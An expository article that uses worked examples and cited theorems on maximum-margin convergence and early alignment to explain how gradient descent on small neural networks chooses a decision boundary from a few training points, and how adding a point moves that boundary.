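# How a small neural network picks its decision boundary from a few training points, and how added points change it

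## How two training points leave the boundary open, and what a third one does

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. In machine learning, a computer builds the classifier from training points, which are example inputs with their correct labels. A neural network is one kind of function that the computer can fit to these points. It multiplies the numbers that make up an input by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sums through simple fixed functions, sometimes in several layers. Training means searching for weights that make the network reproduce the labels of the training points.

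With only two labels, plus and minus, the network computes one number for each input, the score, and the sign of the score is the label. The decision boundary, where the label switches, is the set of inputs whose score is zero. A setting of the weights that labels every training point correctly is a zero-error solution. A handful of training points usually allows a vast number of zero-error solutions, which can disagree about most inputs outside the training set. Training ends at one of them, and its boundary is often not the one a person would have drawn. Researchers disagree about what determines which solution training reaches. Some point to the training procedure, some to the architecture (the arrangement of neurons and connections), and some to the features in the examples.

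### Two points, many boundaries

A rule is a short description of how labels depend on inputs. If the training points are (1, 4), labeled plus, and (−2, −6), labeled minus, two very short rules fit them. The first labels each point by the sign of its first coordinate, and the second by the sign of its second coordinate. The rules disagree wherever the coordinates have opposite signs, which is half of the plane. At (1, −1), for example, the first rule gives plus and the second gives minus, and the training points give no reason to prefer either.

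The smallest network for this problem is a single neuron with two weights, w₁ and w₂, which gives the input (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has no bias term (a constant added to the score), so its boundary is a straight line through the origin, at right angles to the arrow (w₁, w₂). Lengthening the arrow changes the size of the scores but not their signs, so the classifier depends only on the arrow's direction, measured as an angle from the first axis. The first-coordinate rule is at 0 degrees and the second-coordinate rule is at 90 degrees. Every direction between −14 and 161.6 degrees labels both training points correctly. That range covers almost 176 of the 360 degrees, or nearly half of all the classifiers that such a neuron can represent.

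Extra neurons widen the choice of boundary further. A two-layer network has one layer of hidden neurons, and its score is a weighted sum of their outputs. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) write that score as a sum of terms a·φ(v·x), one for each hidden neuron, where v holds the neuron's incoming weights, a is its outgoing weight and φ is a fixed function with a kink at zero. φ is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative numbers by a constant between 0 and 1.

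A network with two hidden neurons shows the difference. Suppose one neuron takes the first coordinate as input and the other takes the second, both apply a leaky ReLU φ that halves negative numbers, and the score is φ(x₁) + φ(x₂). The point (1, 4) scores 5 and the point (−2, −6) scores −4, so this network is also a zero-error solution. Its boundary has a corner at the origin, with one arm passing through (1, −2) and the other through (−2, 1). Both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) fall on the plus side. A single neuron without a bias term can't put both points there, because negating an input reverses the sign of its score.

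### What a person brings to the points

A rule looks intuitive to a person because of assumptions the person already holds. Such assumptions are called inductive bias. Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, uses the term for whatever guides learning when the data allow more than one solution. Ting adds that learning from finite data would be impossible without inductive bias, so the term is not a criticism.

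*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) notes that human experiments give good support for assuming a preference for rules with a short logical description. Applied to the two points, this preference would rule out slanted boundaries such as "x₁ + 4x₂ is positive", which take more words to describe. It would leave both single-coordinate rules, since they are equally short. A shape bias, which the paper mentions people also have, might decide between them. If the first coordinate measured an object's shape and the second its colour, that bias would favour the first-coordinate rule. If the meanings were swapped, it would favour the other rule, even though the numbers were the same.

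People can also judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember, but the answer depends on how they measure similarity. The input (1, −1) is 5 units from the plus point and 5.8 units from the minus point, so a person who goes by distance would call it plus. Seen from the origin, it points 121 degrees away from the plus point and only 63 degrees away from the minus point, so a person who goes by direction would call it minus. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) took the contrast between rules and remembered examples from cognitive psychology and built tests of it for machine learning systems. Standard neural networks generalised more from remembered examples than from rules, and they learned some features more readily than others. They argue that machine learning systems generalise in ways people do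 not expect because these systems often lack human inductive biases. On this account, a counterintuitive boundary can come from different assumptions that also fit the training points, rather than from a malfunction.

### Why the weights keep growing after the last error

Finding a network's assumptions requires looking at how it trains. Training needs a measure of error that responds to small changes in the weights. The share of wrongly labelled points stays constant until some point changes sides, so training usually uses a loss instead. In the logistic loss, plus counts as +1 and minus as −1, and s is a point's label multiplied by its score. s is positive when the network labels the point correctly, and larger when the score lies further on the correct side. The total loss is the sum of ln(1 + e^(−s)) over the training points.

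Gradient descent lowers this total by repeatedly computing the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the current weights, and moving the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Most theorems are about gradient flow because the weights then follow a smooth curve. One unit of time in gradient flow corresponds roughly to the number of gradient descent steps whose step sizes add up to one.

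The logistic loss of a correctly labelled point shrinks as s grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.31 at s = 1, 0.0067 at s = 5 and 0.000045 at s = 10. Once every training point is on its correct side, doubling all the weights doubles every s and so reduces the loss without changing how any point is classified. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the distinction between the scale and direction of the weight vector as essential, because late in training the optimiser mostly lengthens the vector and turns it only slowly.

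Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short proof that this process never ends. Suppose some weight vector separates the training points, putting each on its correct side. Every training point then pushes the current weights at least partly along that vector. These pushes can weaken but cannot cancel, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. With small enough steps, the loss tends to zero and the length of the weight vector tends to infinity. The squared loss, by contrast, can have a minimum at finite weights, where training comes to rest.

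### The direction that gradient descent approaches

Even if the length of the weights diverges, their direction can converge. Soudry and colleagues showed this for a single neuron without a bias term, trained on any set of points it can separate. Under gradient descent with a fixed, sufficiently small step size, the direction converges to the one with the largest margin, whatever the starting weights. The margin is the smallest correct-side score on any training point when the weights are scaled to unit length, which equals the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The points at that distance are the support vectors. The loss contains no term that rewards a large margin. When a training procedure favours some zero-error solutions over others without such a term in the loss, the preference is called an implicit bias.

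The tail of the loss explains this. A point with a large correct-side score s pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^(−s), so points with larger scores lose relative influence exponentially fast as the weights grow. Suppose the weights point along (1, 4) and have grown until the point (1, 4) scores 5. The correct-side score of (−2, −6) is then 7.6, and its e^(−s) is about 7 per cent of that for (1, 4). By the time (1, 4) scores 10, that share has dropped to half a per cent. Eventually only the points with the smallest score still count, and the growing weight vector becomes a sum of positive multiples of these support vectors, which is the property that characterises the maximum-margin solution. Losses with a heavier tail need not behave this way, and Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which losses with polynomial tails did not lead to the maximum margin.

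We can scale any separating weight vector so that the smallest value of label times score across the training points is exactly 1. The vector's length is then one divided by the margin, so the shortest vector has the largest margin. We can therefore compute the limit by finding the shortest weight vector that makes label times score at least 1 for every training point.

For the two training points the conditions are

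- w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 1, from (1, 4) with label plus;
- 2w₁ + 6w₂ ≥ 1, from (−2, −6) with label minus.

The shortest vector that meets the first condition is (1/17, 4/17), which points along (1, 4). It gives 26/17 in the second condition, which is more than the required 1, so it meets both conditions and is the solution. Only (1, 4) is a support vector, and the limit would be the same without (−2, −6). The solution points 76 degrees from the first axis. The margin is 4.12, the distance from (1, 4) to the origin, and no line through the origin can be farther from that point.

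At (1, −1) the solution's score is −3/17, so the label is minus. The second-coordinate rule gives the same label. The neuron and the rule agree on most other inputs too, because their boundaries are only 14 degrees apart, though the boundaries never coincide exactly. When training starts from zero weights, the neuron labels (1, −1) minus from the first step on. This is because the weights are always a sum of positive multiples of (1, 4) and (2, 6), so their direction lies between 71.6 and 76 degrees, and every direction in that range gives (1, −1) the label minus.

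Changing the units can reverse this label. Dividing every second coordinate by four turns the training points into (1, 1) and (−2, −1.5). The maximum-margin direction is then (1, 1), and the third input, now (1, −0.25), gets the label plus. A rule based on the sign of either coordinate gives the same labels in any units, but the maximum-margin boundary depends on distances in the plane. In the original units, the second coordinate is larger in magnitude in both training points, so it has more influence on the boundary.

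The missing bias term also matters. Soudry and colleagues note that one can add it by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, and that their theorem then holds in the enlarged space. The bias then counts towards the size of the weights, unlike in the standard support vector machine, the classical method for finding a maximum-margin boundary. With the extra coordinate, gradient descent on the two training points approaches the boundary x₁ + 4x₂ + 1 = 0, which puts (1, −1) on the minus side, whereas the support vector machine places the boundary halfway between the two points, which puts (1, −1) on the plus side.

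### The third point

The third training point is (1, −1), labeled plus. It is a counterexample, meaning a training point on which two rules that agreed so far give different labels, and it is inconsistent with the second-coordinate rule. Adding it shrinks the range of zero-error directions from 176 degrees to 59, between −14 and 45 degrees. The old direction, at 76 degrees, is outside that range, so the boundary has to move by at least 31 degrees to fit all three points, and in the limit it moves much more.

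The new point adds a third condition, w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. Adding four times this condition to the first gives 5w₁ ≥ 5, so w₁ ≥ 1 and no permitted vector is shorter than 1. The vector (1, 0) has length 1, and its correct-side scores on the three points are 1, 2 and 1, so it is the solution. The weights now point along the first axis, and in the limit the neuron classifies points exactly by the sign of their first coordinate. The boundary has turned by 76 degrees, which changes the label of 42 per cent of the plane. The margin falls from 4.12 to 1, and the support vectors are (1, 4) and the new point.

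Neither rule appears in the arithmetic, so it doesn't support the idea that the learner drops a refuted rule and adopts the surviving one. If the new point were at (1, −2), still labeled plus, the same calculation would again give the direction (1, 0), with the same two points as support vectors. If the new point were at (1, −1) but labeled minus, as the neuron already classified it, the boundary would still move. The third condition would then be −w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, the solution would be (−1/2, 1/2), and the direction would be 135 degrees, which is 59 degrees from where it was. Gradient descent moves away from the second-coordinate rule in this case, even though that rule fits all three points. A point that the classifier already labels correctly can therefore move the boundary a long way if the point lies close to the boundary.

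The corner-shaped network with the score φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) gives the added plus point (1, −1) a score of 0.5, so it classifies the point correctly. The new point's label rules out the 76-degree neuron, but this network is still a zero-error solution.

### How slowly the boundary turns

Gradient descent approaches these limiting directions slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the weights at time t equal the maximum-margin vector times ln t, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all training sets. The loss falls like 1/t, while the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/ln t. Their simplest example has a single training point at (1, 0). This point changes only the first weight, which grows like ln t. The second weight keeps its starting value, so it affects the direction less only because the first weight grows.

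With the three training points, the remainder no longer depends on the starting weights and can be calculated by hand. The limit (1, 0) is one fifth of (1, 4) plus four fifths of (1, −1), so late in training these two support vectors must pull on the weights with strengths in the ratio 1 to 4. A point with score s pulls with strength e^(−s), so the two scores must differ by ln 4. The scores are w₁ + 4w₂ and w₁ − w₂, which differ by 5w₂, so the second weight settles at ln(4)/5, about 0.277, for any starting weights and any small enough step size. The angle closes only because the first weight keeps growing, as ln t + 0.5 in gradient flow.

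| First weight | Angle still to turn | Time in gradient flow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3° | about 12 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 3.2° | about 90 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.6° | about 13,000 | 0.00007 |
| 20 | 0.8° | about 290 million | 0.000000003 |

The values come from the late-time formulas, so the first row is approximate. The angle at a first weight of 20 is half the angle at 10, but reaching 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10.

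The direction turns quickly at first. From zero weights, the first step on the three points goes in the direction (4, 9), at 66 degrees, which misclassifies the new point. The error disappears when the direction passes 45 degrees, within the first unit of time. About a dozen units later, the direction is about 5 degrees from its limit. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, observed the same pattern in simulations, where the direction came close to its limit long before the weights had grown large. The paper also proves that rough alignment arrives much sooner than the asymptotic rate would suggest, but only to within a coarse tolerance that gets coarser as the margin shrinks. For the three points here, the proof would guarantee only that the direction comes within very roughly 65 degrees of its limit, and gradient descent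 gets much closer than that.

The weights align quickly only from a favourable start. If the neuron is trained on the two original points from weights (5, 0), which follow the first-coordinate rule, it already classifies both correctly with wide scores, so their pulls on the weights are tiny. Gradient flow then needs about 2 × 10¹³ units of time before (1, −1) changes from plus to minus. The theorem holds for every start, including this one, but nobody would train for long enough to see it. The rate is also specific to gradient descent. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), the shortfall in margin shrinks like 1/ln t under gradient descent and like 1/t when each step has a normalised length, and some other optimisers approach a different limit.

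Soudry and colleagues looked for the slow phase in a realistic setting. They trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. By pass 400 the training error was 0.07 per cent and the error on held-out images was 9.1 per cent. By pass 4,000 the training loss had fallen from 0.002 to 0.00003, the length of the last layer's weights had grown from 20.3 to 27.5, and the held-out error was 8.9 per cent, but the held-out loss had risen from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory accounts for such a rise, since growing weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes even if there are fewer of them, and Soudry and colleagues advise against using held-out loss to decide when to stop training. The experiment is weak evidence that a late turn of the boundary is useful. The held-out error had already dropped from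 12.4 to 9.1 per cent between passes 50 and 400, while the network was still making training errors, and the theorem does not cover a network that trains all its layers at once.

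## The view that the training procedure picks the boundary

Gradient descent on a single neuron approaches the same maximum-margin direction from any starting weights, but a two-layer network, which trains both layers at once, has no single solution that training always approaches. The argument that gradient descent still determines the boundary is strongest when the two-layer network's starting weights are very small, and it rests on two phases of training. In the early phase, while all scores are close to zero, the hidden neurons turn towards a few directions that depend on the training points. In the late phase, after the network classifies every training point correctly, the weights grow and the margin rises.

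### The late phase

Doubling every weight of a two-layer network without bias terms multiplies its score by four, since each term a·φ(w·x) contains both an outgoing weight a and incoming weights w. The labels therefore depend only on the direction of the complete list of weights, and the margin is again the smallest correct-side score after that list is scaled to unit length. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analysed gradient flow from the moment the total loss drops below ln 2. The network then labels every training point correctly, because a single misclassified point would contribute at least ln 2 to the loss.

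Lyu and Li worked with a smoothed version of the margin, which differs from the real one less and less as the weights grow. They split the motion of the weights into lengthening and turning, and showed that any turning increases the smoothed margin. Since the margin has an upper limit, the weights cannot keep turning at full speed, and every direction they settle on is a stationary direction of the margin problem. This problem is the same as for the single neuron: find the shortest weights for which label times score is at least 1 at every training point. "Stationary" means that the weights satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which for a two-layer network amount to the following:

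- the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron have equal size, ‖w‖ = |a|;
- each neuron's incoming weights satisfy w = a·Σ λᵢyᵢφ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ, where yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1), φ′ is the slope of φ, and the multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 are the same for all neurons;
- λᵢ is zero for every training point that is not a support vector.

At the kink of φ, the slope may take any value between the slopes on either side.

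This result does not guarantee that the direction converges. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth function with the same scaling property on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, showed that the direction does converge for almost all networks in use. Only the maximum-margin direction satisfies the KKT conditions for a single neuron, but many directions can satisfy them for a network, some with smaller margins than others.

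The theorem also has practical limits. For ReLU networks it covers only gradient flow, because the proof for ordinary gradient descent works only for networks without kinks. It does not cover bias terms in general, although the margin of a convolutional network with biases also rose in Lyu and Li's experiments. And it describes what happens as training time goes to infinity. In a two-layer network the length of the weight vector grows like the square root of ln t, so doubling it means raising the training time to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand units to a trillion. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and after 10,000 passes the margin was about 0.00018 and still rising slowly. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of passes.

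### Two stationary boundaries for six points

Lyu and colleagues give an example of how little the KKT conditions can settle. The plus points are (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their negatives (−1, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) are the minus points. With ReLU neurons, one stationary network has the score

φ(x₁) − φ(−x₁) = x₁.

Its boundary is the vertical axis. It uses two neurons, each with incoming and outgoing weights of size 1, so the sum of the squared weights is 4. A different stationary network has three neurons and the score

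φ((x₁ + x₂)/2) + φ((x₁ − x₂)/2) − φ(−x₁).

This score is also exactly 1 on the plus points and −1 on the minus points. The first two neurons each have an outgoing weight of 0.84, and their incoming weights are 0.59·(1, 1) and 0.59·(1, −1). Each adds 1.41 to the sum of squares, and the third neuron adds 2, for a total of about 4.83.

The three-neuron network is stationary with multipliers of 0.71 for the points (1, 1) and (1, −1), 1 for the point (−1, 0), and 0 for all others. The neuron along (1, 1) has a positive input at (1, 1), a negative input at (−1, 0), and an input of exactly zero at (1, −1), where we can take the slope to be 0. The sum in the KKT condition is then 0.71·(1, 1), and multiplying it by the outgoing weight 0.84 gives the neuron's incoming weights, 0.59·(1, 1). The same calculation works for the neuron along (1, −1) with the two plus points swapped. For the third neuron,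 only the point (−1, 0) contributes to the sum.

The margin is one divided by the sum of squares, so it is 0.25 for the straight boundary and 0.21 for the bent one. The bent boundary has a corner at the origin and arms through (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the two networks disagree on about a tenth of the plane. At (−1, 4), for example, the straight network's score is −1 and the bent network's score is 0.5. Both networks satisfy the condition in the late-phase theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't determine which one training produces. The example also works for a leaky ReLU, where φ halves negative numbers, if the outer plus points are moved to about (1, 2.1) and (1, −2.1) and their negatives are moved to match. The bent network is then stationary again.

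### Why neurons turn before they grow

When the weights are tiny, every score is close to zero, and the logistic loss of a point with correct-side score s is close to ln 2 − s/2. Adding up the points and inserting the network's formula turns the total loss into a constant minus one term a·G(w) for each hidden neuron, where

G(w) = ½ Σ yᵢφ(w·xᵢ).

G adds up the neuron's outputs on the training points, with a positive sign for plus points and a negative sign for minus points. (Lyu and colleagues average over the points, which only changes the unit of time.) No term involves two neurons, so at this stage each neuron moves independently of the others. Its incoming weights change at the rate a·∇G(w) and its outgoing weight at the rate G(w). A neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards a direction in which G is larger than in nearby directions, and a neuron with a negative outgoing weight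 turns towards one in which G is small.

For a ReLU neuron, ∇G is half the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the points where the neuron is active, meaning that its input w·xᵢ is positive. This vector, which we call the push D, depends on which points the neuron is active on, but not on the neuron's size. If the outgoing weight is positive and equal to ‖w‖, the length of the incoming weight vector, then ‖w‖ grows at the rate ‖w‖·‖D‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and D, and θ shrinks at the rate ‖D‖·sin θ. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the neuron's size, while the turning rate doesn't depend on it.

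Turning and growing can happen on very different time scales, as in a neuron that is active only on the plus point (1, 4). Half of (1, 4) has length 2.06, so turning from 80 degrees away to within 1 degree takes about 2.2 units of time for any small starting size. Growing a thousandfold takes at least 3.4 units, and growing a millionfold takes at least 6.7. The smaller the starting weights, the more completely the neuron turns before its output matters, which is called early alignment.

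Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. If the starting scale λ is below some threshold, the phase lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/λ), and all weights stay small throughout. By the end, each neuron either points along one of a few directions that G determines or is inactive on all the training points. The theorem excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite their push, since these can take arbitrarily long to turn. It also requires that G have no saddle points, which is always true for inputs with two coordinates. The theorem allows bias terms for the hidden neurons, because one can append a 1 to each input.

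A more serious problem is that early alignment requires the starting weights to be below a certain size. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so widening the network does not undo the alignment. It does depend on the training points, and Boursier and Flammarion say it is unclear how it changes with the number or dimension of those points. With large starting weights, networks can fit the training points while their weights barely change, which researchers call the lazy regime. In that case, early alignment explains nothing about the boundary.

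### What happens to the three training points

The two training points are again (1, 4), labelled plus, and (−2, −6), labelled minus. The ReLU neurons have a positive outgoing weight, and their starting directions are spread evenly over the circle. A neuron is active on a point when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, so neurons pointing between −14 and 166 degrees are active on (1, 4), and those between 161.6 and 341.6 degrees are active on (−2, −6). Training pushes a neuron towards any plus point it is active on and away from any such minus point.

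Neurons that start between −14 and 161.6 degrees are active only on (1, 4), and they turn until they point along it. Those that start between 161.6 and 166 degrees are active on both points, and the combined push along (3, 10) moves them into the first range. Those that start between 166 and 341.6 degrees are active only on the minus point, which pushes them along (2, 6), at 71.6 degrees. They turn whichever way is shorter, so the dividing line is the opposite direction, 251.6 degrees. Neurons below it turn back through 166 degrees and end at (1, 4). Neurons above it turn until they reach 341.6 degrees, where they are no longer active on the minus point and not yet active on the plus point. Nothing pushes them any more, so they stay there, with zero output on both training points. Neurons that start between 341.6 and 346 degrees also have zero output on both points and don't move.

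The silent share is therefore (90 + 4.4)/360, or about 26 per cent, and the other 74 per cent turn to (1, 4). The plus point (1, −1) activates neurons from 225 degrees through zero to 45. Adding it changes the pushes as follows.

| Starting direction | Active on | Push along | Final direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −14° to 45° | (1, 4) and (1, −1) | (2, 3) | (1, 4) |
| 45° to 161.6° | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
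| 161.6° to 166° | (1, 4) and (−2, −6) | (3, 10) | (1, 4) |
| 166° to 225° | (−2, −6) | (2, 6) | (1, 4) |
| 225° to 239° | (−2, −6) and (1, −1) | (3, 5) | (1, 4) |
| 239° to 341.6° | (−2, −6) and (1, −1) | (3, 5) | (3, −1) |
| 341.6° to 346° | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |

The last two rows cover 106.9 degrees, or about 30 per cent of the circle, and the other rows cover about 70 per cent. The direction (3, −1), at 341.6 degrees, is at right angles to the minus point. On one side of this direction, the neuron is active on the minus point, which pushes it away. On the other side, only (1, −1) pushes the neuron, and it pushes the opposite way, so the neuron settles in the direction (3, −1).

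So the new point hardly affects the neurons that were already useful, and mainly gives a direction to neurons that would otherwise have become inactive. The neurons at (1, 4) are inactive on the new point because their input there is negative. The two groups also grow at very different rates. Each group's growth rate is the value of G at the unit vector in its direction, which is 2.06 for (1, 4) and 0.63 for (3, −1). By the time the first group has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown about eightfold.

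The late phase of this example can also be worked out by hand. Neurons with a negative outgoing weight turn mainly towards (−2, −6) when there are two points and towards (−3, −5) when there are three. With two points, the KKT conditions then leave a single possible score,

φ((x₁ + 4x₂)/17) − φ(−(x₁ + 3x₂)/20).

Lyu and colleagues prove this kind of uniqueness for ReLU networks with neurons of both signs whenever points with the same label form acute angles and points with different labels don't. The new point breaks that condition, because it lies 121 degrees from (1, 4). But neurons at (1, 4) never become active on it, and neurons near (3, −1) never become active on (1, 4). If training brings the loss below ln 2, the only stationary direction compatible with these groups has the score

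φ((x₁ + 4x₂)/17) + φ((3x₁ − x₂)/4) − φ(−(x₁ + x₂)/8),

which is 1 on both plus points and −1 on the minus point.

The boundary of the two-point ReLU network is almost straight. Its left arm lies at 164 degrees, and on the right the score is zero in a thin wedge between 341.6 and 346 degrees. Adding the third point moves the left arm by only 11 degrees, to 153, but moves the right arm by about 80 degrees, to 262, so the boundary now has a corner. The single neuron's whole boundary turned when the point was added, and its final rule was "the sign of the first coordinate". That rule labels the input (−4, 3) minus, but the ReLU network labels it plus.

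A network with the score φ(x₁) − φ(−(x₁ + x₂)/8) also fits the three points and satisfies the KKT conditions. It labels (−4, 3) minus. Its squared weights add up to 2.35, compared with 2.42 for the corner network, so its margin is slightly larger. But it needs a neuron along (1, 0), and when training starts from very small weights, no neuron stays there. As the first row of the table implies, a neuron near (1, 0) turns past 45 degrees, stops being active on the new point and continues to (1, 4). Here the early phase determines which stationary direction the late phase can reach, and it rules out the one with the larger margin.

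### Symmetric data: a straight line with the largest margin

On the six-point example, the early phase has the opposite effect. Every plus point x has a matching minus point −x, and a ReLU neuron is active on exactly one of the two (unless its input is zero). The pair contributes the same push either way, so G is linear, and for the six points G = 1.5·w₁. All neurons with a positive outgoing weight turn to (1, 0), and all those with a negative one turn to (−1, 0). No neurons remain along (1, 1) or (1, −1), the directions the bent boundary would need.

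Lyu and colleagues prove that this holds generally for two-layer leaky ReLU networks without biases. Their data must be symmetric, meaning that the negative of every training point is also in the set with the opposite label, and a straight line (or plane, in more dimensions) must separate the labels. They show in one theorem, which concerns only the margin, that every network with the largest possible margin on such data has a straight boundary. The proof replaces each neuron by a scaled-down pair, one with the original weights and one with all signs reversed. On symmetric data this doesn't lower the margin, and it makes the score linear, because φ(z) − φ(−z) is a multiple of z.

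The other theorem concerns training. If the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow converges to exactly this maximum-margin straight boundary, with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) over the random starting directions of m neurons. That is one half for two neurons and 99.8 per cent for ten. The remaining cases are those in which all neurons end up on the same side. The proof follows the whole course of training:

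1. Near zero, all neurons align with the label-weighted average of the training points or with its negative.
2. As the weights grow, the network behaves almost exactly like one with two neurons, one for each of these directions.
3. The two-neuron network converges to the maximum margin, and the large network, once close enough to that direction, stays close to it.

The average in the first step need not be the final direction. Add the negatives of the three training points, with opposite labels, so that (−1, −4), (2, 6) and (−1, 1) join the set. The early direction is then (4, 9) and the limit is (1, 0), just as for the single neuron trained on the three points alone. For the ReLU network the negatives make a difference, because without them the boundary has a corner. (The theorem requires a leaky ReLU, but its factor for negative numbers can be as close to zero as one likes.)

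Lyu and colleagues compared trained networks with a support vector machine. They drew between 10 and 100 random points in 50 dimensions, labelled them with a linear rule, and moved the two classes slightly apart to leave a gap. The networks had 100 hidden neurons and random starting weights at a thousandth of the standard He initialisation scale. When trained on 10 points, the network misclassified 30.5 per cent of 10,000 test points and the support vector machine 30.2 per cent. With 50 points the figures were 5.9 and 6.4 per cent, and with 100 points both were 2.9 per cent.

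Lyu and colleagues also plotted the boundaries on planes through the origin and found them close, which is more direct evidence than similar error rates. The network still made slightly fewer errors at eight of the ten sample sizes, by as much as 2 percentage points with 30 training points. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because the data were not described as symmetric and the network had bias terms, which the experimenters implemented as an extra coordinate of 0.1. A constant extra coordinate always breaks the symmetry, because negating an input also negates the constant. The results suggest that the preference for a straight maximum-margin boundary extends somewhat beyond the proven case, at least for starting weights this small.

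### When training keeps a straight boundary with a small margin

Without symmetry, a bent boundary can have the largest margin, and the two phases can then favor different boundaries. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the plus points lie along two horizontal lines, at heights 1 and −1, starting just to the right of the vertical axis. The minus points lie at height 0, well to the left of the axis. The vertical axis separates the labels but passes very close to the nearest plus points.

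For example, let the plus points begin at (0.01, 1) and (0.01, −1) and the minus points at (−1, 0), and let φ be a leaky ReLU that halves negative numbers. Ignoring bias terms, the best straight boundary has a margin of 0.005. The two-neuron network φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(x₁ − x₂) has a boundary with a corner at the origin and a margin of 0.09, about 18 times as large. As the plus points approach the axis, the straight boundary's margin shrinks to zero, while the network's stays near 0.09.

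Gradient flow from small weights nevertheless converges to the straight boundary if the average push is strong enough in one direction. Lyu and colleagues create this push by using more plus points than minus points and a small extra coordinate for the bias. All neurons with a positive outgoing weight then align with a single direction and grow faster than those with a negative one. They act as one neuron and fit all the training points before any other neuron has grown. The late phase then improves the margin only as far as is possible with one neuron. When Lyu and colleagues ran gradient descent with small steps on this example, again from a thousandth of the He initialisation, the boundary was straight. They also prove that adding three points can produce the same outcome on any separable data set.

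This case is better evidence than the symmetric case that training influences the boundary. On symmetric data, the assumption that networks simply find the largest margin predicts the right boundary without any reference to early alignment. Here that prediction is wrong, even though any network with two hidden neurons can represent the bent boundary.

Early alignment can even prevent a network from fitting its training points. Boursier and Flammarion show this for regression, where the network has to reproduce numbers instead of signs and the loss is the squared error. In their example, three inputs near −1, 0 and 1 have targets near 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU neurons with biases can fit these points. But when training starts from small weights, all neurons with a positive outgoing weight align with one direction, are active on all three points, and act as a single linear function. Giving any other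 neuron a negative outgoing weight would only increase the loss, so the network stays at the best straight line, which predicts roughly two thirds everywhere. No number of neurons or amount of training changes this. With enough noisy examples, however, the same effect improves predictions on new inputs, as Boursier and Flammarion (2025) found in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*.

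### Data that no line can separate

Lyu and colleagues' theorems about the final boundary assume that a straight boundary can separate the labels. Their general theorems about the late phase and about early alignment do not need this assumption, but they do not determine the final boundary. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, tried to follow training further on data that no line can separate. They studied a very slightly smoothed ReLU and showed that, early in training on general data, the neurons cluster at the directions where G is largest in absolute value, except for neurons so small that their effect on the boundary is negligible. The clusters persist until the weights have reached ordinary size. The number of clusters depends on the training points and not on the width of the network, so a network with thousands of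 neurons can behave like one with only a few.

To cover the whole of training, they needed more specific data. Their plus points cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and their minus points around (0, 1) and (0, −1), possibly with further coordinates. No straight line separates the two labels. G then has four extreme directions, one at each cluster centre. If the clusters are tight, a network with 20 neurons has a roughly 99 per cent chance of capturing all four. Four equally large ReLU neurons along these directions give the score |x₁| − |x₂|, whose boundary is the two diagonals.

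The step from the early phase to the final boundary is less well supported here than on separable data. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a large network converges to this solution if a network with four neurons, started along the four directions, does so. They did not prove that the small network does, but they showed that the direction it is expected to converge to has a larger margin than any nearby direction, and they tested the rest by experiment. In one run, the four neurons started with sizes from one ten-thousandth to one ten-millionth and ended almost equal in size.

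They also trained a network of 4,096 ReLU neurons with random starting directions, and almost all of them gathered in the four predicted directions. When they reduced the angle between the clusters from 90 to 60 degrees, the neurons gathered at −90, −30, 90 and 150 degrees, again the extremes of G. If the plus clusters lie on the line at 0 degrees and the minus clusters on the line at 60 degrees, these directions are at right angles to the clusters with the other label, much as the second group of neurons in the three-point example settled at right angles to the minus point.

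Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained a deeper network, the 18-layer ResNet-18, on pictures that stack a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph in the training set, but the pairs were random in the test set. At several points during training, they fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer's outputs on test pictures to predict the class of the photograph. Its accuracy peaked at about 45 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for a network trained on the photographs alone.

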